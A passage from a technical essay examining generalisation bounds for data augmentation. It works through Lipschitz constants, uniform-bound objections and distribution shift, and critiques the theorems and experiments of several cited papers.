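| COLLAB | 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

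A bound below 1 may still not be useful. Suppose the loss is one minus the probability assigned to the correct class. With two classes, a model that always assigns probability one half to each has a loss of exactly 0.5, so its excess risk is at most 0.5 without any training. The published deviation term alone is above 0.5 on IMDB-BIN and only slightly below it on PROTEINS and DD.

Part of the problem is that the proof is looser than it needs to be. Abbahaddou and colleagues assume that replacing one graph can change the average loss by up to $2/N$, but the most it can change is $1/N$ when the loss is between 0 and 1. This doubles their limit on $u_4$. With the empirical complexity, a tighter proof would still give 0.47 for MUTAG.

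The deviation term falls to 0.05 at about 88,000 graphs in the published version of the bound and at about 3,000 in the smaller version. GRATIN's gains averaged 1.5 percentage points, far less than the deviation term in either version on these datasets.

### Lipschitz constants of deep networks

The distance term is harder to evaluate because it contains a Lipschitz constant, and computing a neural network's exact constant is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Rectified linear units have a constant of 1, so they don't change the product.

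The product is a valid upper limit, but it equals the true constant only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers have stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by $1/3$, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, while the product is 9. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about 3.5 billion.

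Measurements on trained networks show the same effect. For one small network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product of 997.5, a tighter upper bound of 406.7, and a largest observed value of 27.9. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product with a lower bound, the largest local stretching factor at any training example. For ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound. It was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

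The true constant lies between these limits, and Khromov and Singh found signs that it is close to the lower one. On a two-dimensional toy problem, they checked a million points across the whole input space. The largest value they found was 144.2, compared with a lower limit of 135.8 and an upper limit of 389.1. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they blended the 1,000 images with the largest stretching factors into a million new inputs. This shifted the distribution of stretching factors upwards by less than a factor of two.

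Better upper bounds exist, but they are harder to compute. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), a survey of estimation methods, describes one that is exact for networks of rectified linear units on a bounded set of inputs but takes far more computation than the product. For graph convolutional networks, larger graphs add to the problem. The formula that gave a factor of 36 for graphs with 20 nodes gives about 500 for 284 nodes, the average in DD, if the other quantities stay the same.

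The local values also seem to be more informative about generalisation. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) used each kind of estimate in a measure meant to predict how well networks generalise. The measure scored higher with the largest local value on the training set than with the product in 13 of 16 comparisons.

A developer can't put an observed value into the theorem, because the proof needs a constant that holds for every model in the class. Even if they could, the bound would be useful only when augmented examples are very close to the originals. With the observed constant of 27.9, the term $2L\Delta$ would reach 1 at an average distance of 0.018, and with the product of 997.5, at 0.0005. The break-even point is even more sensitive to $L$ because it depends on its square. If it is at 600,000 examples with the observed constant, it would be at about 470 with the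 product.

### Objections to uniform bounds

Even with a perfect Lipschitz constant, the bound would still include the complexity term, which has drawn two well-known objections. One comes from 2016, when Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in CIFAR-10 random labels and found that standard networks could learn all of them. The complexity of the losses is then at its maximum of 0.5, so the complexity term in the bound is 1, whether the actual labels are random or correct.

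One response is to consider only networks with small weights, since fitting random labels tends to need larger ones. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which no such restriction gives a useful bound. In these cases, every model that training returns has a small risk, but even a uniform bound over only these models is close to 1.

A small version of their linear example uses 100 training examples with labels 1 and −1. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to 0.05 times the label, and a million noise coordinates that form a random vector of length 1. Training multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results to get the weights.

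- On a new example, the informative coordinate adds $100\times0.05^2=0.25$ to the score for the correct label. The noise typically changes the score by about 0.01, so the classifier is almost always right.
- Now reverse the noise in all 100 training examples and keep the informative coordinate. Each example's own noise lowers the score by 1, to about −0.75, so the same classifier is wrong on all 100.

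The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. So for almost any sample, the model trained on its reversed version has a risk near 0 but a loss of 1 on the original. Its generalisation gap is about −1. The standard bound limits only positive gaps, but its complexity term also limits how far the training loss can exceed the risk, so that term must be close to 1.

Augmentation removes the obstacle in this example. If the developer adds a copy of each input with its noise reversed, the noise cancels in the sum and training returns the same classifier for every sample. This works because reversing the noise is an exact invariance, which the developer has to know beforehand.

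### A bound by way of a simpler network

In *Generalization bounds via distillation*, Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021) use Rademacher complexity rather than an algorithm-dependent bound, and apply it mainly to a simpler network. They start with a small residual network that has a test error of 6.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 per cent on MNIST. Its observed generalisation gap is around 0.1, but the standard bound is about $10^{15}$.

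*Distillation* trains a second network $g$ to reproduce the outputs of the original network $f$. Hsu and colleagues added a penalty on the complexity of $g$ and doubled the penalty's weight at each stage. The bound for $g$ fell by a factor of about $10^{10}$, while the outputs of $g$ hardly changed.

To carry this over to $f$, they use an inequality for the class probabilities $p_f$ and $p_g$ of the two networks:

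$$\text{error rate of }f\le2\,\mathbb E\|p_f(x)-p_g(x)\|_1+2\,\mathbb E\big[1-p_g(x)_y\big].$$

The first expectation compares the two networks without using labels, so a developer can estimate it on artificial inputs. The second involves only the simple network, so a bound with low complexity applies to it.

Hsu and colleagues draw $m$ such inputs. Half the time they take a random point from the whole input space, and otherwise they add Gaussian noise to a training input. If the density of real inputs is everywhere at most $\kappa$ times the density of artificial ones, the expected difference between the networks on real data is at most $\kappa$ times the expected difference on artificial data. For smooth densities, $\kappa$ approaches 4 as the training set grows. An average difference of 0.01 on the artificial inputs would then add 0.08 to the bound.

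The complexity of the original network now depends on $m$ instead of $N$, and the developer can make $m$ as large as computing time allows. Each artificial input counts as a full sample, as it would if it came from a fixed generator, and the factor $\kappa$ accounts for how the artificial inputs differ from real data. With 50,000 training images and $\kappa=4$, the deviation term is 0.16 for $m=N$ and 0.05 for $m=100N$.

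This scheme is much less practical for images than it looks from the formula. In the smoothest case that the theorem covers, the noise has standard deviation $N^{-1/(2+d)}$ for $d$ input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, so with 50,000 images and pixel values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.996. The two networks would have to agree on artificial inputs that are little more than noise.

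A reduction from $10^{15}$ by a factor of $10^{10}$ also leaves a bound of about $10^5$ on an error rate. The method is more convincing for comparing networks. Hsu and colleagues trained networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 units per layer on MNIST. Before distillation, the margins divided by the complexity bound differed greatly between widths, despite similar test errors. After distillation, they were nearly the same. Randomising a quarter of the labels clearly shrank these margins, so the distilled measure distinguishes real labels from random ones.

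They also derived a bound that needs no augmented data. It shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples rather than four times as many.

### How many real examples an augmentation is worth

Although the bounds are numerically loose, experiments can still test the prediction about sample size. A gain from augmentation that shrinks as the dataset grows is weak evidence for the distance term, because the saving in complexity, $(1-\rho)C/\sqrt N$, also shrinks under exact invariance. A more specific prediction is that a biased augmentation eventually does harm as the dataset grows.

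The CIFAR-10 runs by Chen and colleagues can't test this because they compare only two dataset sizes, 50,000 and 25,000 images. Each run also made 200 passes through its data, so the networks with half the data took half as many training steps.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, covered a much wider range, from 1,000 to 192,000 images, with a fixed number of training steps. They used CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10. They fitted a curve of the form $aN^{-c}+b$ to the accuracy of networks trained without augmentation, and used it to estimate how many ordinary images would give the same accuracy as an augmented dataset.

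The table shows this *exchange rate* for 48,000 original images. A rate of 2 means that augmentation helped as much as doubling the dataset. TrivialAug applies one transformation, chosen at random from a list of 14.

| Augmentation | One fixed copy in place of each original | Fresh random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| Crops | 0.98 | 2.59 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 0.99 | 3.79 |
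| Vertical flips | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops | 0.70 | 4.00 |
| Colour changes | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first column roughly reflects the harm from changing the distribution, since the network trains on only one altered copy of each image. The second column adds the benefit of averaging over many copies. Horizontal flips and crops do almost no harm. TrivialAug does a lot, but averaging more than makes up for it. The blur is the same every time, so averaging can't offset its harm.

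The strongest augmentation also lost its advantage fastest as the dataset grew. At 50,000 images, TrivialAug with flips and crops was worth about 100,000 extra images, according to the fitted curves. Horizontal flips were worth less at that size but should help up to about 350,000 images, an extrapolation beyond the dataset's 193,523 training images. The rates are also rough, since the extrapolated 4.00 in the table would mean 144,000 extra images instead of 100,000.

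The break-even formula produces the same pattern. Take $C=1$ and compare a strong augmentation with $\rho=0.3$ and $LD=0.01$ to a weak one with $\rho=0.7$ and $LD=0.001$. With 1,000 examples, the strong one lowers the excess-risk bound by 0.024 and the weak one by 0.017. Their break-even points are 4,900 and 90,000 examples, so with 10,000 examples only the weak one still lowers the bound. Geiping and colleagues also found that wider networks benefit more from augmentation, as expected if wider networks have a larger $C$.

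Another of their results does not fit the complexity term. They compared networks built to be exactly invariant to horizontal flips with ordinary networks trained on flipped copies. The invariant networks did worse on small and medium datasets and caught up only as the data grew. If invariance were the only benefit of augmentation, they should have done at least as well on the small datasets.

Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation during training, which leads to flatter minima, where the parameters can move further before the loss rises. On CIFAR-10, their flatness score was 11.4 without augmentation and 16.3 with fresh random flips and crops. It was 8.2 with four fixed copies of each image, all in the same training step. None of the Rademacher bounds includes a term for this effect.

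### Recent results with little data

*PhaseCLIP* (2026) adapts a pretrained vision-language model to classify satellite and aerial images from a handful of examples per class. The table compares its average gain from augmentation, in percentage points, with a gain that starts at the same value and shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$:

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
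| Measured gain | 3.69 | 3.24 | 2.78 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| Gain under $1/\sqrt N$ | 3.69 | 2.61 | 1.85 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

If augmentation added a constant amount to the error, the gain from it would fall faster than $1/\sqrt N$. The gain fell more slowly than that, so the results agree with the general trend but show no sign of a distance term, at least up to 32 images per class.

*Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) reports a similar decline for object detection with a small network. Augmentation raised mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for this task, by 2.0 points with 5,000 images, 1.6 with 20,000 and 0.6 with 35,000. A larger network gained much more and kept its advantage on larger datasets, which again fits a break-even point that grows with $C$. In *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (2026), augmentation based on known causal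 relations between variables also beat no augmentation on small samples, by a margin that shrank with more data.

Whether the gain shrinks can depend on the measure. In *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people by their veins, augmentation raised accuracy most on the smallest datasets, with 1,476 and 2,200 images. These datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison is not a clean test. On a dataset with 11,000 images, accuracy was already high without augmentation, but Mixup still cut the equal error rate from 0.30 to 0.07 per cent. (This is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.)

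*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) found an actual reversal when it varied the size of a text dataset from 500 to 5,000 examples. New texts written by a language model had a small advantage over classical augmentation with up to 1,000 examples and did worse with several thousand. This matches the calculation for a strong and a weak augmentation, but it compares two kinds of augmentation, so it doesn't establish that the generated texts did worse than no augmentation.

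Other results contradict the rule that less data means a larger gain. With one training strategy in *Equally Critical* (2025), only random resized crops helped when samples were few. Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, gave a slight advantage only with more than 16,000 samples per class. With a second strategy, all the augmentations helped at every dataset size. If complexity is already at its maximum on small datasets, that could explain why some methods start to help only on larger ones, but the study did not measure complexity.

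*Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) tested training sets as small as four scans. It used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true kidney tumours and is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.844 with real scans alone, and 0.774, 0.855 and 0.819 after adding synthetic tumours from three versions of a generator. The second and third versions cut the false-positive rate from 16.4 per cent to about 2 or 3 per cent, but chance could explain their differences in Dice score from real scans alone.

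The choice of scans mattered more than the choice of augmentation. Across ten different sets of four scans, the score for the best version ranged from 0.733 to 0.923. With four independent examples, the deviation term in the standard bound is 0.61, so the bound also allows chance to outweigh any effect of augmentation.

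## What the bounds predict when test data come from a different distribution

The bounds so far assume that new examples come from the same distribution $D$ as the original training data, but in practice they often come from a different one. A developer may train a tumour detector on slides from three hospitals and then sell it to a fourth, whose slides have a different colour.

Let $Q$ be the distribution of the test data and $D_T$ that of the augmented training examples. Only one step in the proof of the bound on the gap has to change. The difference $u_1$ now compares a model's expected loss on $Q$ with its expected loss on augmented data. The coupling argument limits it to $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between $Q$ and $D_T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class then satisfies

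$$\text{risk}_Q(f)-\overline{\text{train}}(f)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}+L\,W(D_T,Q).$$

The excess risk is now measured relative to the best model for $Q$, and its bound again contains the distance between the training distribution and $Q$ twice. Without augmentation, this distance is $W(D,Q)$. The distance between original and augmented examples no longer appears in the bound.

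### Two shifts of the same length

Suppose all training inputs are at 0 and all test inputs at 2. One augmentation moves half of the training examples by $+1$, and another moves half of them by $-1$. The table also includes two longer moves.

| Augmentation | Distance from the originals | Distance to the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Half moved by +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
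| Half moved by −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |
| Half moved by +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half moved by +4 | 2 | 2 |

With $L=0.2$, the shift by $+1$ lowers the distance term for the gap from 0.4 to 0.3, and the shift by $-1$ raises it to 0.5. Both shifts put the augmented examples equally far from the originals, so we can't use any measure of that distance to tell which shift lowers the term.

Closeness to the originals does limit how much can change. By the triangle inequality,

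$$|W(D_T,Q)-W(D,Q)|\le W(D_T,D)\le\Delta.$$

An augmentation with $\Delta=0.5$ can raise or lower the distance to the test data by at most 0.5, and the shifts by $+1$ and $-1$ reach these limits. So an augmentation that stays close to the originals can't help or harm much through the distance term. Cutting the distance from 2 to 0.5 would require moving the examples by at least 1.5 on average, and choosing the right direction requires some knowledge of $Q$.

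*On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* gives a theorem that compares only original and augmented data. Such a theorem can cover shifted test data only by adding the distance between original and augmented data to the distance between original and test data. The sum is $2+0.5=2.5$ for both shifts, and it is always smallest with no augmentation.

*SAT-LDM* (2025) chooses its training set using a bound that includes the distance between training and test data. It watermarks images that a diffusion model generates from users' prompts. Earlier methods trained the watermark on external images, but *SAT-LDM* trains it on images from the diffusion model itself, which should be closer to the images that users generate.

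There is also some evidence that closeness to the originals matters under distribution shift. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five augmentation methods on corrupted images, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar visual styles. Every method that produced at least some copies near the originals improved overall robustness. StyleAug, which repaints images in random styles, produced no copies near the originals and did not improve overall robustness.

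An augmentation can meet this criterion without having a small average distance, though, for example by leaving half of the images unchanged and making the rest unrecognisable. Many of the test images were also corrupted versions of ordinary ones, and mild corruption leaves an image fairly close to the original.

### When inputs and labels are related differently

A distance between inputs doesn't account for changes in the labels, so it can miss the worst kind of shift. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs but every label is reversed, the distance is 0, and a model that is perfect on the training data is wrong on every test example.

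Let $q$ be the share of test inputs to which the training rule and the test rule assign different labels, and suppose that augmented copies have the right labels under the training rule. The earlier argument for copies with wrong labels then applies to the test data:

$$\big|\text{risk}_Q(f)-\overline{\text{risk}}(f)\big|\le q+L\,W'.$$

Here $W'$ is the distance between the augmented data and the test data relabelled by the training rule, where a difference in label again counts as $1/L$. Augmentation can lower $W'$, but it can't lower $q$ as long as the augmented examples' labels follow the training rule.

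Total variation covers both kinds of shift, because it compares distributions of input-label pairs. The inequality in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* therefore still holds when the relation between inputs and labels changes. If only the labels change, the total variation equals $q$.

ColoredMNIST is a dataset made to test this case. It contains coloured digits with two possible labels, and the shape of a digit predicts its label with 75 per cent accuracy. Colour predicts the label with 90 and 80 per cent accuracy in two of the domains, but with only 10 per cent accuracy in the third.

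Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization*, trained networks on the first two domains and tested them on the third. Their augmentation adds random noise to the hidden features. Accuracy was 10.0 per cent without the noise and between 9.8 and 10.2 per cent with it, in several combinations with other methods. The networks had evidently learned to predict the label from colour, and the noise did not break the link between the two.

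Giving every training digit a random colour would break the link between colour and label. The total variation distance between training and test data would fall from 0.75 to 0.40, and a network would have to rely on shape, which predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time in all three domains. But to choose this augmentation, the developer has to know that colour is the unreliable feature.

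### Changing only the unreliable features

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) study how to use such knowledge. One of their examples is recognising animals in photographs from fixed cameras. The background differs from camera to camera, but some features of it help predict the species at any camera. For example, a savanna makes an elephant more likely. Other features, such as the number of trees, predict the species only by coincidence, because there are few training cameras, and more photographs from the same cameras don't remove the coincidence.

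They distinguish three kinds of augmentation. A *generic* one, such as a mirror flip, leaves the background features unchanged. A *domain-invariant* one randomises everything that varies between cameras, including the habitat. A *targeted* one randomises the trees and keeps the habitat.

Gao and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, training without augmentation does badly on new domains if there are fewer training domains than domain-dependent features. For example, 50 cameras are too few when 10 habitat features and 90 coincidental ones depend on the camera. Targeted augmentation leaves only the 10 habitat features to learn, and 50 cameras are enough for that.

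A smaller version of the model shows what happens to the distances. Each site has a habitat value $r$ and a tree value $s$, which are independent and have standard normal distributions, and the label is $r$. All the training data come from one site with $r=s=1$, so every label is 1. Least squares without an intercept, choosing the smallest weights that fit best, gives these results:

| Augmentation | Weights on $r$ and $s$ | Squared error at new sites | Distance from training to test inputs |
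|---|---|---|---|
| None or generic | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Domain-invariant: random $r$ and $s$ | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Targeted: random $s$ | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Domain-invariant augmentation makes the input distribution match the test distribution exactly, but it has the highest error because the labels no longer match the habitat. Treating the label as a third coordinate doesn't correct the ranking, since the distance is about 1.2 for domain-invariant augmentation and 1.6 for targeted augmentation, which has the lower error. A Wasserstein distance accounts for every sufficiently smooth model, while the error depends only on the model that training returns. So even the distance to the test data isn't a reliable way to choose the better augmentation.

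The experiments used three real datasets. The scores below are in per cent, macro-F1 for animals and birds and accuracy for tumours:

| Task | Training domains | Targeted augmentation | Best alternative | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in photographs | 243 cameras | Paste the animal onto a background from a camera that has recorded the same species | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 3 hospitals | Vary the colour of the stain | 75.3 | 90.5 |
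| Birds in recordings | 9 microphones | Paste the call into a recording from the same region and vary the volume | 31.8 | 37.8 |

Pasting an animal onto another background can change most of the pixels, so these copies are far from their originals. They help because they differ from the originals in a useful direction. However, each task needs its own augmentation, and the one for animals also needs the outline of every animal.

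### Training on small optimisation problems and testing on large ones

In *Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the test problems differ in size from the training problems. The task is to speed up programs that solve optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. These programs repeatedly split a problem into smaller subproblems, choosing a variable to split on each time. A graph network can learn to imitate a slow rule that chooses well.

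AdaSolver augments a problem by using a second network to delete about 1 per cent of its variables, constraints or the links between them. The second network learns to pick deletions that raise the first network's loss.

Liu and colleagues state the bound for shifted data with a loss of Lipschitz constant $1/2$ and a distance term of $W(D_T,Q)$. They conclude that augmentation lowers the bound if it reduces the distance to the test data to a third or less. To limit how much the complexity can rise, the proof correctly uses the distance between each augmented problem and its original, but the last line replaces this, without justification, with the distance between augmented and *test* problems.

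The conclusion itself is also false. Suppose that along one feature the training problems are at 0, the test problems at 0.6 and the augmented problems at 0.8. Augmentation then reduces the distance to the test data from 0.6 to 0.2, a third of its original value. Let every model have a loss of 0.5 on every training problem, so the complexity there is 0. Away from 0, let the losses spread out at the permitted rate, so that at 0.8 the class can produce any pattern of 0.1 and 0.9 losses on the augmented problems, and the complexity is 0.4. Apart from the deviation term, the bound rises from $0.6$ to $0.2+2\times0.4=1.0$.

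AdaSolver's design also makes this condition hard to meet. To remove two thirds of the distance to the test data, an augmentation has to move the training data at least two thirds of that distance. AdaSolver instead penalises distance from the originals and discards copies that a third network can tell apart from them. It also makes problems smaller by deleting parts, while the test problems are up to 16 times as large as the training problems. Liu and colleagues never measure the distance to the test data. When they added parts instead of deleting them, the results were about the same, so for such small changes it seems not to matter whether the problems grow or shrink.

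A second theorem, for networks that learn by trial and error, assumes that each splitting step multiplies the distance between two problems by at most $L_1$. With $L_1=2$ and ten steps, the distance term grows by a factor of 1,023 without discounting. There may be no finite $L_1$, because a tiny change in a problem can make the network choose another variable.

The experiments, which include a control that deletes parts at random, are more informative than the theorems. The table shows the average solving time on problems of the training size and the *primal-dual integral* on problems about four to eight times as large. The integral is the gap between the best solution found so far and the best value still possible, summed over the solving time. Lower is better for both measures.

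| Problem | Seconds, training size: none / random / AdaSolver | Integral, larger problems: none / random / AdaSolver |
|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 9.25 / 6.13 / 6.28 | 11,899 / 15,551 / 10,691 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 2.20 / 1.70 / 1.63 | 1,301 / 1,328 / 1,155 |
| Facility location | 51.63 / 33.24 / 34.51 | 10,297 / 9,473 / 6,644 |
| Maximum independent set | 11.09 / 7.26 / 7.39 | 3,532 / 5,684 / 3,591 |

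Random deletion cut solving times by 23 to 36 per cent on problems of the training size. On larger problems it increased them in three of four cases, by as much as 61 per cent, even though Liu and colleagues reported the best of ten settings for each size. So the same kind of augmentation can help when test data resemble the training data but hurt when the distribution shifts. On the larger problems, AdaSolver beat no augmentation in three cases and was slightly worse in the fourth.

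Each size has only 32 test problems, and the results for random deletion are unstable. On auctions three times the training size, its average solving time was 465 seconds in the main comparison and 194 seconds in another with longer training.

The loss in the theorem may also be the wrong thing to bound. On new problems of the training size, AdaSolver imitated the slow rule less well than the network without augmentation did, but solved the problems faster.

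### Noise in the hidden features

The augmentation that failed on ColoredMNIST did better on DomainBed, a benchmark that trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out. Zhu and colleagues combined it with a penalty on differences in loss between training domains and tested the combination on four image datasets. They report an average accuracy of 67.1 per cent, compared with 63.8 for ordinary training and 64.6 for the penalty alone. One of the four dataset averages doesn't match the detailed results, which give an overall average of 66.9, still higher than the next best method's 66.4.

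Their theorem doesn't explain the gain. It limits the complexity of linear predictors with weights of length at most 1 by

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2+k}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the largest length of a feature vector, $k$ the number of features and $n$ the number of *augmented* examples. With ten copies per original, $n$ is ten times $N$, which repeats the mistake of counting copies as independent examples. The noise averages to zero, so averaging a linear prediction over the copies leaves it, and its complexity, exactly as it was.

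Even with the enlarged count, the bound isn't always lower. Zhu and colleagues argue that $k$ is negligible because $n$ is much larger, but $k$ has to be small compared with $R^2$. Their network has 512 features, so with ten copies the bound falls only if $R$ is above about 7.5. The theorem also has no term for the test domain, which matters more for their purpose, so it would give the same value for a new photograph collection and for reversed labels.

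In the benchmark, augmentation also lowered accuracy in some cases. When the training images were photographs, paintings and cartoons, Mixup lowered accuracy on sketches from 73.6 to 68.3 per cent. On wildlife photographs, it raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points at three camera locations and lowered it from 34.0 to 30.0 per cent at the fourth. Its effect depended on the test domain, as one would expect if the distance to $Q$ is what matters.

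### Augmenting the test examples

A developer can also shorten the distance by moving the test inputs towards the training data, provided that their labels stay the same. In the one-dimensional case, moving the test inputs from 2 to 1 halves the distance.

In *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026) tried augmentation at test time on *few-shot* classification. A trained network receives one labelled image, the "support", for each of five classes it has not seen before, and has to classify further images, the "queries". Their method rotates or stretches an image, adds noise, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model guided by the original. It then averages the network's features for the original and the new version, without changing the network.

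The first of their two theoretical arguments concerns averaging the answers of two classifiers, one for the original image and one for the copy, which each answer $+1$ or $-1$. If both have the same error rate and they disagree on a share $d$ of images, averaging reduces the risk by $d/4$. For example, if both have an error rate of 30 per cent and they disagree on 20 per cent of images, the risk falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

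This gain comes from how the risk is defined. When the two classifiers disagree, their average is 0, which counts as a quarter of an error. But a classifier has to give an answer, and if it picks a label at random in these cases, its error rate is still 30 per cent.

The second argument is that averaging features tends to shorten the longest feature vector, which lowers the bound $BR/\sqrt N$ for linear predictors. Bai and colleagues prove that the longest vector gets shorter with probability above one half if original and augmented features have the same distribution. But halving all feature vectors would also lower the bound, without changing any predictions of a classifier that picks the nearest class. The bound also has no term for differences between support and query images, or between the new classes and the training classes.

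So the case for the method rests on the experiments. These are the accuracies on miniImagenet, a standard few-shot dataset, with one extra version of every support and query image:

| Extra version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3 |
| Rotation, warping and colour changes | 57.9 |
| Diffusion model without the original as a guide | 53.9 |
| Full method | 67.1 |
| Another real image of the same class | 78.0 |

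Ordinary augmentation at test time lowered the score by more than five points, and unguided generation lowered it by more than nine. Part of the full method's gain may come from the huge external collection of images used to train its diffusion model, Stable Diffusion.

Bai and colleagues also varied which images they augmented, using a simpler classifier with a baseline of 60.0 per cent. Adding three extra versions of the query images alone gave 60.3 per cent, and doing the same for the support images alone gave 61.8 per cent. Augmenting both gave 64.9 per cent, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains. They attribute the weaker result for support images alone to a mismatch with the unaugmented queries, the kind of difference that $W(D_T,Q)$ measures.
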